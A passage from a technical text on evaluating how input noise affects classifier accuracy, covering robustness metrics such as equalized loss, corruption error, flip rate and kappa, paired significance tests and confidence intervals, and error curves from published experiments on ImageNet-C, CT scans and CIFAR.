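| Equalized loss of accuracy | e′ / (1 − e) | 0.21 | 0.25 | A |

If the data in use are always this noisy, only the error rate at this noise level matters. The rise from the clean set is how many extra errors the noise causes per 100 cases, so a sensor that removed all the noise would prevent 15 errors per 100 cases with A and 10 with B.

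The ratio is the error rate with noise divided by the clean error rate. It can make a small increase look large. A classifier whose error rate rises from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10, although the noise adds less than one error per 100 cases. The ratio is undefined if the clean error rate is zero, as it was for both networks in the MATLAB letter test.

Relative loss of accuracy is the number of right decisions that the classifier loses to noise, minus the number of wrong decisions that noise corrects, divided by the number of right decisions on the clean set. Siedel and colleagues' relative change is the same quantity with the opposite sign. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015) object in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness* that relative loss favours poor classifiers. For example, a classifier that guesses between two equally common classes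 gets a perfect relative loss of 0.

They propose equalized loss of accuracy instead, which adds a penalty for errors on the clean set:

equalized loss = relative loss + e / (1 − e)

For A this is 0.158 + 0.053, and for B it is 0.114 + 0.136. The guessing classifier now scores 1 at every level, much worse than either. An older measure compares the error with the best achievable error, but Sáez and colleagues reject it because that limit is rarely known.

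Scher and Trügler point out that both loss measures come from research on noise in training data. The formulas need only two error rates, so they also work for a fixed classifier, but the result then describes that classifier rather than the method that trained it.

Equalized loss combines two questions in one number, and the weight it gives to each is arbitrary. A tester who knows how often the noise occurs can do better. If a share t of the cases in use are noisy, the overall error rate is

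(1 − t)e + t·e′

If a fraction t of cases are noisy, the expected error is 5 + 15t percent for A and 12 + 10t percent for B. A is better for every t from 0 to 1, so B's smaller rise is no reason to choose it. A third classifier, C, has an error of 12% on clean cases and 18% on noisy ones. C is better than A only if more than about 78% of cases are noisy. Its equalized loss, 0.205, is slightly better than A's 0.211, so anyone relying on that measure would choose C even if noise were rare.

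### Totals over several levels

With three or more levels, it is tempting to reduce the results to one number. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, do this for ImageNet-C, which contains 15 types of damage at five severities. For each type, they add up the classifier's error rates and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image network that serves as the reference:

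corruption error = Σ e′ / Σ e′(reference)

relative corruption error = Σ (e′ − e) / Σ (e′ − e)(reference)

If a reference classifier's error rate rose from 20% on the clean set to 40% at a single level, A would have a corruption error of 0.5 and a relative corruption error of 0.75, and B would have 0.55 and 0.5. Corruption error compares classifiers by their error rates on damaged pictures, and relative corruption error compares them by how much their error rates rise, so the two measures still rank A and B differently. ResNet-50, a newer network than AlexNet, averages 76.7% on corruption error and 105% on relative corruption error, which means it makes fewer errors than AlexNet on damaged pictures but its error rate rises more.

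The reference classifier cannot change the order of two classifiers on one type of damage, because both of their error rates are divided by the same number. It can change their order on the average over several types. Suppose the reference gets 80% of foggy pictures and 20% of bright ones wrong. Classifier X gets 60% and 10% wrong, while Y gets 50% and 15% wrong. X has the lower average corruption error, 0.63 against 0.69, because the reference's error rate on bright pictures is a quarter of its rate on foggy ones, which makes errors on bright pictures count four times as much. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any reference will do, even one that is always wrong. With that reference, the averages would be 35% for X and 32.5% for Y, so Y would have the lower error.

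A sum over levels also hides the level at which a classifier fails. A classifier with error rates of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 55% has the same total as one with 15% at all five levels, but the first does badly only at the highest level, which may never occur in use.

### Counting changed decisions

Error rates limit the flip rate but do not determine it. With two classes, A's flip rate must lie between 15% and 25%. It is 15% if noise corrects none of A's clean errors, and 25% if noise corrects all of them and causes new errors on 20% of the cases. For B, the range is 10% to 34%.

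Suppose that in 1,000 cases the noise makes 160 of A's correct decisions wrong and 10 of its wrong decisions right, while for B the numbers are 150 and 50. B's error rate rises less, by 10 percentage points compared with 15 for A, but its decisions change more often, with a flip rate of 20% compared with 17%. That matters if people see the decisions and expect a repeated case to get the same answer.

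Cohen's kappa adjusts the share of unchanged decisions for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), with c = p₁q₁ + … + p_K q_K

Here p is 1 minus the flip rate, p_k is the share of clean decisions for class k, and q_k is the share of noisy decisions for class k. Kappa is 1 if no decision changes and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. If A and B both split their clean decisions evenly between two classes, c is 50%, and kappa is 0.66 for A and 0.60 for B.

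Kappa is more sensitive than the flip rate to changes in a rare class. Suppose a two-class classifier assigns 100 of 1,000 cases to the rare class without noise and 100 with noise, and 17% of its decisions flip. Chance agreement is 82%, so kappa is 0.06. The low value is fair because only 15 of the original 100 cases stay in the rare class, and 85 different cases replace the others.

The adjustment becomes misleading when all the clean decisions are for one class. Kappa then drops to 0 as soon as a single decision changes, and is undefined (0 divided by 0) if none change. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues calculated kappa separately for easy and hard cases, and they report that some of the easiest groups consisted mostly of one class. This may partly explain the JRip classifier's low kappa on easy digits, although many of its decisions did change.

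For noisy copies, Hendrycks and Dietterich's "flip probability" is the flip rate as defined here, while their "flip rate" is that number divided by AlexNet's flip probability. For gradual changes, such as a picture that slowly tilts, they compare each frame with the one before it. If the decision changes once, halfway through a sequence of 31 frames, only 1 of the 30 comparisons counts as a flip, although half of the 30 later frames have a different decision from the first. For networks that return a ranked list, they also measure how much the order of the top five answers changes.

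### What one total can hide

The error rate can stay the same while the errors become much more harmful. Suppose the classifier in the running example screens 500 ill and 500 healthy people. On the clean set, it misses 25 ill people and raises 25 false alarms. With noise, it misses 45 and raises 5 false alarms. The error rate is 5% both times, but the share of ill people missed rises from 5% to 9%. If one miss does as much harm as ten false alarms, the total harm increases by about 65%.

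The remedy is to report results for each class. Peng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and Numerical Investigations on Robustness*, did this for a network that recognizes which part of the body a CT scan shows. They scanned a plastic model of a human body 150 times at each of four positions, using their scanner's lowest radiation dose. A lower dose makes the picture noisier. In their formula, noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the dose setting, so it was 2.8 times as strong as at the clinic's usual setting for high-quality scans.

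| Body part | Decisions changed by noise |
|---|---|
| Brain and neck | 18% |
| Chest | 57.3% |
| Abdomen and pelvis | 0% |
| Leg and foot | 28.7% |

The overall flip rate was 26%, which does not describe any of the four well. Even a breakdown like this doesn't show which classes the changed decisions moved to. In the next example, a classifier reads 300 letters and, without noise, assigns 100 each to C, O and Q.

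| Clean decision | C with noise | O with noise | Q with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| O | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 25 | 75 |

With noise, the classifier answers "O" 155 times. If all its clean decisions were right, 35% of those answers are wrong. Counting only flips would miss this and make O look like the most robust class, because none of the O decisions flip. Peng and colleagues use this kind of table and call it a confusion matrix for robustness. It compares noisy decisions with clean decisions instead of the right answers, so unlike an ordinary confusion matrix, it needs no labels.

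Fabra-Boluda and colleagues saw noise shift decisions toward one class in this way. Among the hardest digits, JRip answered "1" for 160 cases without noise and for 244 when they added noise to every case. At the extreme, a classifier gives the same answer to every noisy input, and the consequences depend on which answer it is. If a fire alarm always rings in thick dust, the fault is at least easy to notice, but an alarm that never rings in those conditions is more dangerous than its error rate suggests.

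### Separating a change from chance

Suppose noise raises the number of errors in the running example from 50 to 70. Another 1,000 cases would have given somewhat different numbers, so the rise could be an accident of which cases the tester happened to use. The obvious check is to treat the two error rates as results from separate samples. The standard error of their difference is then

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.07 × 0.93 / 1,000) = 1.06 points

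The rise of 2 points is 1.9 standard errors (z = 1.9), just short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. But this calculation ignores that both sets contain the same cases. The classifier tends to get difficult cases wrong in both, so much of the chance variation cancels out.

The paired test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, uses only the cases that changed between right and wrong. Suppose 35 cases are newly wrong and 15 are newly right. If noise were equally likely to spoil and to correct a decision, these 50 cases would behave like 50 tosses of a coin. The difference between heads and tails in 50 tosses has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7, so

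z = (35 − 15) / √(35 + 15) = 2.8

A difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about once in 200 tests. The formula leaves out the other 950 cases because the classifier was right both times or wrong both times, so they give no information about the direction of change.

The paired test therefore needs the result for each case, not just the totals. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives an example in which two models get 99.7% and 99.6% of 10,000 cases right. In one version, only the first model is right on 11 cases and only the second is right on 1, which gives z = 2.9. In the other, those counts are 25 and 15, which gives z = 1.6. The accuracies are the same in both versions, but only the first version is good evidence that the models differ.

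When few cases change, the coin-toss probabilities should be calculated exactly. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing language models, switches to the exact test below 25 changed cases. Because the exact test is conservative, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, prefer the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses mid-p when fewer than 20 cases change.

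The choice between the exact test and its mid-p version can decide whether a result falls below the usual 5% limit. With 9 cases newly wrong and 2 newly right, the exact test gives a probability of 6.5% and mid-p gives 3.9%. With 35 newly wrong and 15 newly right, the probabilities are 0.7% and 0.5%, so the choice hardly matters. Testers should choose the version before they see the results.

The same test works for any yes-or-no property of a case. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) applies it to whether all the people or models judging a medical text agree, before and after a change to the text. A tester can also check for a collapse into one class by applying the test to the numbers of cases that enter and leave that class. In the example with three letters, 55 cases entered O and none left, so z is 7.4. In the screening example, there are as many newly wrong cases as newly right ones, so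 the test on all 1,000 people detects no change. Among the 500 ill people, however, there are 20 more misses, and the test detects a clear change if no other decisions in that group changed.

### How large the change could be

A small probability shows that a change is probably real but not how large it is. For that, the tester needs an interval. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating it from the difference on each case. A newly wrong case counts as +1, a newly right case as −1 and every other case as 0. If a cases are newly wrong and b newly right out of n, the standard error of the rise is

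√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n

For 35 and 15 in 1,000 cases, the standard error is 0.70 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the observed rise, so the real rise is probably between 0.6 and 3.4 points. If the tester ignored the pairing, the interval would run from −0.1 to 4.1 points, and the same precision would require about 2,300 cases in each set instead of 1,000.

Separate intervals for the two error rates can be misleading. The Wilson method, a standard formula that Chandrahas also provides, gives intervals of 3.8% to 6.5% for the clean set and 5.6% to 8.8% for the noisy set. These overlap, even though the paired test shows a clear change.

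Before running the test, the tester can estimate how many cases it needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of δ at the 5% limit,

n ≈ 7.85 · s / δ²

where s is the share of cases that change between right and wrong. With s = 5% and δ = 2 points, this gives about 980 cases. To detect a rise of 1 point with the same s, the tester needs about 3,900. In an example in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a set of 500 cases would detect a real difference between two classifiers only about a quarter of the time, while 2,000 would detect it almost 80% of the time.

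A small test that finds no significant rise is therefore weak evidence that the noise is harmless. To support that claim, the tester should decide in advance what rise is too small to matter, for example 1 point, and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets limits of this kind in advance. If 4 cases are newly wrong and 3 newly right in a set of 1,000, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6 points, and the tester can reasonably call the change negligible. With 2 newly wrong and 1 newly right in a set of 100, it runs from −2.4 to 4.4 points, so the tester can't rule out a rise of more than 1 point.

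### More noise draws or more test cases

The result of a noise test depends on chance in two ways. The tester happened to use these cases and not others, and the random numbers happened to push some of them over the decision boundary. Repeating the test with new noise reduces only the second kind of variation. If δᵢ is the expected change in error for case i, vᵢ is the variance of that change between noise draws, and the tester makes k draws per case, then

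variance of the measured rise = (variance of δᵢ + average of vᵢ / k) / n

Miller gives this formula for language models that answer the same question several times. Wang (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, 2025) points out that ordinary classifiers rarely have this second kind of variation, because they give their best answer each time. In a noise test, however, the tester adds it deliberately.

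Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases lie so close to the boundary that noise flips each of them half the time, and that the classifier gets 70 of them right and 30 wrong on the clean set. On average, noise makes 35 of the right answers wrong and 15 of the wrong answers right, as before.

| Test cases | Noise draws per case | Classifier runs with noise | Standard error of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.70 points |
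| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.52 points |
| 1,000 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.50 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.50 points |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.22 points |

Doubling the number of cases helps as much as making an unlimited number of draws. Extra draws are still worthwhile because they need only computer time, while new cases need correct labels. After about ten draws, more draws help little.

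Whether the questions or the repeated answers add more variation depends on the data. Wang found that for language models, the repeated answers usually add more once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with typical scores have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired test to find a significant difference. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

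When each of 1,000 cases has ten noisy copies, the tester should first average the ten results for each case and then calculate the standard error from the 1,000 averages. A common mistake is to treat the copies as 10,000 independent cases, which in the example would give a standard error of 0.22 points instead of the correct 0.52. The tester can also use the bootstrap, which means drawing 1,000 cases at random, allowing repeats, and calculating the rise with all ten noisy copies of each case drawn. The tester does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

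The same applies to test cases that belong together, such as several scans of one patient. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points for one model, but the correct figure was 1.34.

Sometimes the test cases are all that matter. Wang mentions a driving theory test with public questions, where a learner needs to know only those questions. If a machine will only ever read 26 fixed letter shapes, repeated noise draws on those shapes are enough. In the CT experiment, other pictures matter too. Peng and colleagues measured the flip rate for each picture quite precisely, using 150 real scans and 1,000 simulated noise patterns for each position. But they had only one picture per body part, and a different slice of the chest could have a flip rate far from 57%.

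Training the classifier adds a third source of variation, which matters when a tester is judging a type of network rather than one finished product. Peng and colleagues trained their network 100 times on the same data with the same settings. At the lowest dose, some decisions changed in 14 of the 100 copies, so a test of a single copy would usually have found no change.

### Several levels and several classifiers

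Each extra comparison is another chance to find a rise that isn't real. If numerical noise has no effect at any of three levels, and the tester applies the 5% limit to each, the chance of at least one false result can be almost 15%. Holm's method keeps that chance at 5% or below. The tester sorts the three probabilities from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 5%/3, the next with 5%/2 and the last with 5%, and stops at the first one that is above its limit.

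Suppose the probabilities are 4% at the low level, 3% at the medium level and 0.01% at the high level. The high level passes because 0.01% is below 1.7%. The medium level fails because 3% is above 2.5%, so the low level fails too, even though 4% is below 5%. Chandrahas used Holm's method on a published ranking of nine language models that had answered 14,042 questions. After correcting for all 36 pairs, he found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking could be due to chance. He had only the total scores, so he could not use a paired test, which might have confirmed more gaps.

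Differences between levels are easier to see if the tester reuses the same random numbers at every level, multiplied by a larger σ each time. A case then receives a stronger version of the same disturbance, so less of the difference between levels comes from chance.

When a set contains wrong expected outputs, or replaced vectors with a predictable error rate, the tester should compare the measured error with the predicted error. Testing only whether the error differs from that of the clean set would just confirm that the tester altered the set.

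To compare two classifiers' rises, the tester has to test the difference between them directly. Finding that only one rise is significant doesn't show that the two differ. With the counts above for A and B in 1,000 cases, A's rise is 5 points larger than B's. If the two classifiers' changes are unrelated, the 95% interval for this difference is 1.4 to 8.6 points, so B's rise is probably smaller than A's.

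A's lower error rate with noise, 20% against 22%, is less certain. The difference is significant only if one classifier is right and the other wrong on at most 104 cases. If A alone is right on 80 cases and B alone on 60, for example, z is only 1.7. A's 7-point advantage on the clean set is clear however much their errors overlap, because z is at least 5.4. The tester can therefore say that A is better on clean data and probably not much worse than B with noise.

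### When there are no errors

At the low level, a good classifier may make no errors. The usual formula for the standard error, √(e(1 − e)/n), then gives zero, even though the true error rate may be above 0%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300 and p = 1%, this is 4.9%, so 1% is roughly the highest error rate consistent with a perfect score by the usual 5% standard.

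If a classifier makes no errors in n cases, the upper limit on its error rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, because an error rate of p gives a 5% chance of seeing no errors when np = −ln 0.05, or about 3. To show that an error rate is below 0.1%, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 cases without an error. *Missing data as data* attributes this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing the harms of medical treatments, recommends it for samples of more than 30 and warns that seeing no harmful events does not prove a treatment harmless. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other levels of confidence. At 99%, the limit is about 4.6/n, or 1.5% for 300 cases without an error.

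The rule also works for flips. If none of 1,000 decisions changes, the real flip rate could still be about 0.3%.

The cases must be independent. If the 300 results are ten noisy copies of each of 30 cases, and the copies tend to be right or wrong together, the tester may learn little more than 30 cases would show. The upper limit on the error rate would then be close to 10%. In the original letter test, neither network made an error in 2,600 decisions at σ = 0.05. That limits the average error rate on those 26 letter shapes to about 0.12% at that noise level.

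## How error changes with the level in published experiments

An error curve plots the error rate against the level. For numerical noise, its shape depends largely on how far the test cases lie from the decision boundary. The table shows the error rates that the flat-boundary formula gives for two sets of cases, all of which the classifier gets right without noise. In one set, every case is at distance 1 from the boundary. In the other, the distances are spread evenly from 0 to 4.

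| σ | Error, all at distance 1 | Error, distances from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 16% | 10% |

The error rate stays near zero and then climbs steeply when all the distances are equal, but rises in a straight line when they vary. Published experiments contain both shapes, as well as curves that hardly rise and curves that differ by class. These shapes can also have other causes, such as unequal class sizes or noise in the training data.

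### Gradual rises

Nettleton and colleagues tested four methods on thirteen two-class problems with 150 to 768 cases and four to nine features. Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence, C4.5 builds a decision tree, IBk copies the class of the most similar training case, and SMO places a flat boundary as far as it can from both classes.

The noise level applies to each feature separately, as in the KEEL data sets. It is the share of a feature's values replaced with random numbers from that feature's range. The table shows the average error rates of classifiers trained on the original data.

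| Method | No test noise | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 9.9% | 12.3% | 26.3% |
| C4.5 | 10.7% | 13.3% | 26.3% |
| IBk | 9.2% | 11.4% | 25.7% |
| SMO | 12.8% | 14.2% | 22.7% |

The curves for Naive Bayes, C4.5 and IBk are almost the same. Error rises by 2 to 3 points at 10% noise and by about 16 points at 50%. This gradual rise suggests that the cases lie at many different distances from the boundary. Averaging can also produce it, because thirteen curves that each jump at a different level have a smooth average. Results for single problems vary. On one breast cancer dataset, Naive Bayes was among the most accurate methods without noise and among the least accurate at 50%.

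Noise in the training inputs did less harm than noise in the test inputs. With 50% noise in the training inputs and unchanged test data, the error rates were 11.9% for Naive Bayes, 13.7% for C4.5, 17.7% for IBk and 15.2% for SMO. The researchers' general conclusion that training noise causes the most difficulty therefore seems to rest on wrong training labels, which at the 50% level raised the error rate to 32% for Naive Bayes and 61% for SMO. The procedure only changed labels from the common class to the rare one, which can make the rare class look like the common one.

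For images, the best-known experiment of this kind is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made 75 damaged versions of each ImageNet validation picture, with 15 types of damage at five severities:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the random arrival of light) and impulse noise
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

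The damage also varies within a type, so no two pictures have the same fog. All the pictures are saved as JPEG files, which adds slight compression damage even to a "Gaussian noise" picture.

In 2019, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% on undamaged pictures, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. On damaged pictures, with errors added up over five severities, it made between 57% (brightness) and 89% (frosted glass) as many errors as AlexNet. SqueezeNet, a small network, made 34% more errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed pictures, despite a slightly lower error rate (41.8%) on undamaged ones. Newer networks have long since outperformed all three, but researchers still use the pictures. Because the published scores combine all five severities, they don't show whether errors rose gradually or suddenly.

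### Flat curves

A flat curve suggests that noise rarely changes a right decision into a wrong one. SMO's curve was the flattest of the four, with a rise of 10 points at 50% noise. Nettleton and colleagues attribute this to SMO's tendency to choose the common class. If a classifier chooses that class most of the time anyway, it makes few other decisions that noise could turn wrong.

They checked this with the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, which is the square root of their product. This mean is zero if the classifier gets every case of one class wrong. Without noise, SMO scored 61% and the other methods 78% to 82%. With 50% test noise, SMO scored 45% and the others 53% to 61%. At this noise level, SMO had the best average rank by ordinary accuracy and the worst by geometric mean. The differences in rank were not significant at the 5% level for either measure.

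Always choosing the larger class would give an average error rate of about 30% over the thirteen problems at any noise level. At 50% noise, the four methods' error rates were only 4 to 7 points lower, so stronger noise could not have raised them much further unless it made the methods worse than always choosing the larger class.

Fabra-Boluda and colleagues also found some flat curves. For a few of the 18 models, including a rule learner called PART, neither the share of noisy cases nor their difficulty made much difference to the decisions. Their three public data sets contain 20,000 printed letters, 5,620 handwritten digits and 5,456 sets of sensor readings from a robot that follows walls.

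Those steady decisions may still have been wrong. The researchers left out the labels because noise may change the true class of a case. Such a change seems unlikely for most digits at their noise strength of 0.2, so an error rate would also have been useful.

The noise may also be too low to reveal a weakness. In the opening example with every case at distance 1, a tester who stopped at σ = 0.25 would see a flat curve and miss the steep rise at higher levels.

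### Fitting a formula to the curve

With many levels, a tester can describe the shape of the curve with a formula. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, tested fixed networks at 101 noise levels, from σ = 0 to σ = 1. Three of their five networks are classifiers, for heart disease, breast cancer and handwritten digits. For these they used the Brier score, a form of squared error, instead of the error rate:

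Brier score = average over the cases of ½ · Σ (y_k − p_k)²

Here p_k is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y_k is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. At each noise level, they estimated the value that the score stays below in 95% of noise draws. They then divided it by the score without noise, so the curve starts near 1. They call the result a robustness curve and fit a Gompertz function to it:

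f(σ) = d + (a − d) · exp(−exp(−b(σ − c)))

The curve is S-shaped and rises from about d towards a. The parameter b sets its steepness, and c is the value of σ at which it rises fastest. The fit was very close for all five networks, but a formula with four adjustable numbers can fit many smooth S-shaped curves. The formula is less reliable outside the tested range. For breast cancer, the fitted upper limit a is 10.1, but the curve reaches only 5.2 at σ = 1.

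The Brier score equals the error rate if the network is always completely certain of its decision, but otherwise the two can change by different amounts. Suppose there are two classes, and noise lowers the probability of the right class from 0.9 to 0.6. The Brier score rises from 0.01 to 0.16, although the decision is still right. If the probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49, the score rises only from 0.24 to 0.26, but the decision is now wrong. A robustness curve can therefore rise while the error rate stays the same. A tester could fit the same function to error rates, but the published values of a, b, c and d would not apply.

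Dividing by the clean score can also make a poor classifier look robust. The last two columns below come from the fitted curves for noise in all numerical features.

| Data | Clean error rate | Clean Brier score | Increase at σ = 1 | Brier score at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 14.7% | 0.106 | 1.9 times | 0.21 |
| Breast cancer | 2.8% | 0.020 | 5.2 times | 0.11 |
| Digits | 2.1% | 0.014 | 29 times | 0.40 |

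The heart disease curve is the flattest, but that network's score at σ = 1 is about twice as bad as the breast cancer network's. The heart disease score had less room to rise because a network that gave both classes a probability of 50% in every case would score 0.25, which is only 2.4 times the heart disease network's clean score.

Levene and Harris also rank the five networks with an index that removes a and d from the formula, so the ranking depends on where each curve rises within its own range, not on how far it rises. A network that predicts cancer death rates ranks first, although its squared error at σ = 1 is more than 90 times the clean value. The heart disease network ranks fourth.

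For classifiers, they suggest treating the "knee" of the curve, where it bends upwards most sharply, as the limit of acceptable noise. This limit can be too high. For the digits, the knee is at σ = 0.19, where the score is already 2.8 times the clean score.

Their results can also be used to check the earlier rule that noise of strength σ in a share p of equally weighted features acts like noise of strength σ√p in all of them. The breast cancer network's score doubles at σ = 0.30 when every feature is noisy. The rule predicts that it will double at 0.35, 0.43 and 0.61 when 75%, 50% and 25% of the values are noisy, and the fitted curves match these figures to two decimal places. For the digits, the rule predicts 0.18, 0.22 and 0.31, but the fitted curves give 0.20, 0.28 and 0.46. The rule can therefore hold for a neural network, but it does not hold for all of them.

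### Sudden rises

A jump in the error rate at the lowest noise level suggests that many cases lie very close to the decision boundary. This may be why noise cut the number of times the rule learner JRip chose "6" from 479 to 256 in the easiest group of digits that Fabra-Boluda and colleagues tested.

One possible explanation is that a rule's limit is set at a very common value. Suppose a rule for "6" requires a feature to be no greater than 0, and the feature is exactly 0 in most sixes. Even very weak noise then pushes about half of those values above 0, so the error rate jumps as soon as any noise is added and hardly changes as the noise gets stronger. A tester can check for this by repeating the test with much weaker noise. If the feature can only be a whole number, rounding the noisy value, as Levene and Harris do, removes the problem at low noise levels.

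A jump can also come from the way the tester prepares the data. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) report error rates at each severity of ImageNet-C in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*. They took two trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches, and trained them further with and without added noise.

| Further training | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
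|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no noise | 20.1% | 57.1% | 62.4% | 69.2% | 76.5% | 82.1% |
| Transformer, Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 53.7% | 58.8% | 65.5% | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 23.8% | 75.1% | 79.0% | 83.2% | 87.7% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix and impulse noise | 23.3% | 73.8% | 77.7% | 81.9% | 86.6% | 90.1% |

Without added noise, the transformer's error rate rises by 37 points from the clean pictures to severity 1, then by another 25 points over the next four severities. For the ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, the first increase is 51 points.

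The damage alone may not have caused these jumps. In this study, a ResNet-50 trained without AugMix or noise got 79.1% of the pictures with altered brightness wrong. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results, ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet on those pictures, so its error rate was at most 57%, even if AlexNet got every picture wrong. The two ResNet-50 networks had similar error rates on clean pictures, 25.8% and 23.9%. The further training may explain some of the difference, or the damaged pictures may have been scaled or cropped differently from the clean ones.

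To check whether the preparation of the pictures causes errors, the tester can put undamaged pictures through the same preparation as the damaged ones, including saving them in the same file format, and measure the error rate on this "severity 0" set. If it is much higher than the ordinary clean error rate, the preparation is causing errors. Without this check, comparisons between networks in the same study are more reliable than the absolute error rates, provided that all the networks received the same pictures.

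### Curves that differ by class

An average curve can combine classes that noise affects very differently. In the CT-scan experiment by Peng and colleagues, noise changed more than half of the decisions for the chest but none for the abdomen and pelvis. The obvious explanation is that the four pictures lie at different distances from a decision boundary.

The flat-boundary formula can be used to estimate how the curves would continue. The clinic's usual setting for high-quality scans produces a little over a third as much noise as the lowest dose. If the formula holds, going from the lowest dose to the usual setting would reduce the share of changed decisions from 28.7% to about 6% for the leg and foot, and from 18% to about 0.5% for the brain and neck. The leg and foot rate would then be about 11 times the brain and neck rate, compared with 1.6 times at the lowest dose, so the ratio between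 two classes at one noise level is a poor guide to the ratio at other levels.

The formula cannot predict the chest curve, because it never gives a flip rate above 50%. The measured rate of 57.3% may be above that limit by chance, since the 95% interval for 150 scans runs from about 49% to 65%. The boundary could also be curved, or several other classes could be close by.

Differences in difficulty can look like differences between classes, and the reverse. Fabra-Boluda and colleagues estimated difficulty with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form,

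probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the difficulty of the case. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right. When ability is 2 units higher, the chance is 88%. The researchers used up to 2,000 published sets of answers for each data set.

For most models, stability fell as difficulty rose, but not linearly. For others, such as Naive Bayes, the share of noisy cases mattered more than difficulty. Some of the easiest groups consisted mostly of one class, so a steep curve for easy cases may reflect a problem with that class rather than with easy cases in general. A tester can check this by comparing easy and difficult cases within each class.

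The error rate for a single class can even fall as the level rises. JRip chose "1" more often among the hardest digits. If some of those digits were ones it had missed before, its error rate on ones may have fallen even as it mistook more of the other digits for ones.

### Training on the tested noise

A network may have a flat curve because it met the same noise in training. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, show how large this effect can be. They trained a ResNet-18 network on 45,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and damaged between 0 and 100% of the training pictures. They used three types of damage, each at a mild, a moderate and a strong level:

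- Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5
- salt-and-pepper noise, which turns 5, 10 or 20% of the pixels to their lowest or highest value
- blur with a width of 0.5, 1 or 2

They repeated each experiment ten times and tested the networks on 10,000 other pictures, either all clean or all damaged.

A network trained only on clean pictures had an error rate of about 75% on test pictures with strong salt-and-pepper noise. When 10 to 20% of the training pictures had the same noise, the error rate fell to about 9%. The error rate on clean pictures rose only from roughly 8% to 9%, even with larger shares of noisy training pictures. Training on some blurred pictures reduced the error rate on strongly blurred pictures from about 80% to below 20%. Most of the improvement came from the first 10% of damaged training pictures.

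After this training, the curve for salt-and-pepper noise is almost flat from the clean pictures to the strong level. But the researchers tested each network only on clean pictures and on the type and strength of damage used in its training. The results show that the network learned to handle that damage, but not whether it became more robust in general. With three types at three levels, there are 72 other combinations of training damage and test damage, all of which could be tested with the existing networks.

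Wiemann and colleagues tested their networks on more types of damage than they used in training. Their method adds noise to every picture in some rounds of training and leaves the other rounds clean. For weak Gaussian noise, they explain the effect with an approximation:

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

The loss is the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and Tr(H) is the sum of its curvature in each direction around an input. Noisy rounds therefore favour networks whose loss changes little when an input moves slightly. This also helps with small changes other than Gaussian noise, because they move the input too. Clean rounds keep the network from losing details that heavy noise would hide.

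The next table shows how the error rate of a WideResNet, trained for 100 rounds on CIFAR-100, changed with the number of rounds that used Gaussian noise. The error rates are averages over five severities. The column for noise damage is calculated from two published averages, one for all 15 types of damage and one without the three noise types.

| Noisy rounds | Clean | Noise damage | Other damage |
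|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 75% | 47% |
| 20 | 25% | 60% | 43% |
| 50 | 28% | 46% | 42% |
| 100 | 43% | 46% | 52% |

The network trained with noise in every round has the smallest rise in error under noise, only about 3 points over its clean error rate. It also makes the most errors on clean pictures and on pictures with other damage. The network trained with 50 noisy rounds does equally well on noisy pictures and makes far fewer errors on the rest. Judging the networks by how much their error rate rises under noise would therefore lead to the wrong choice.

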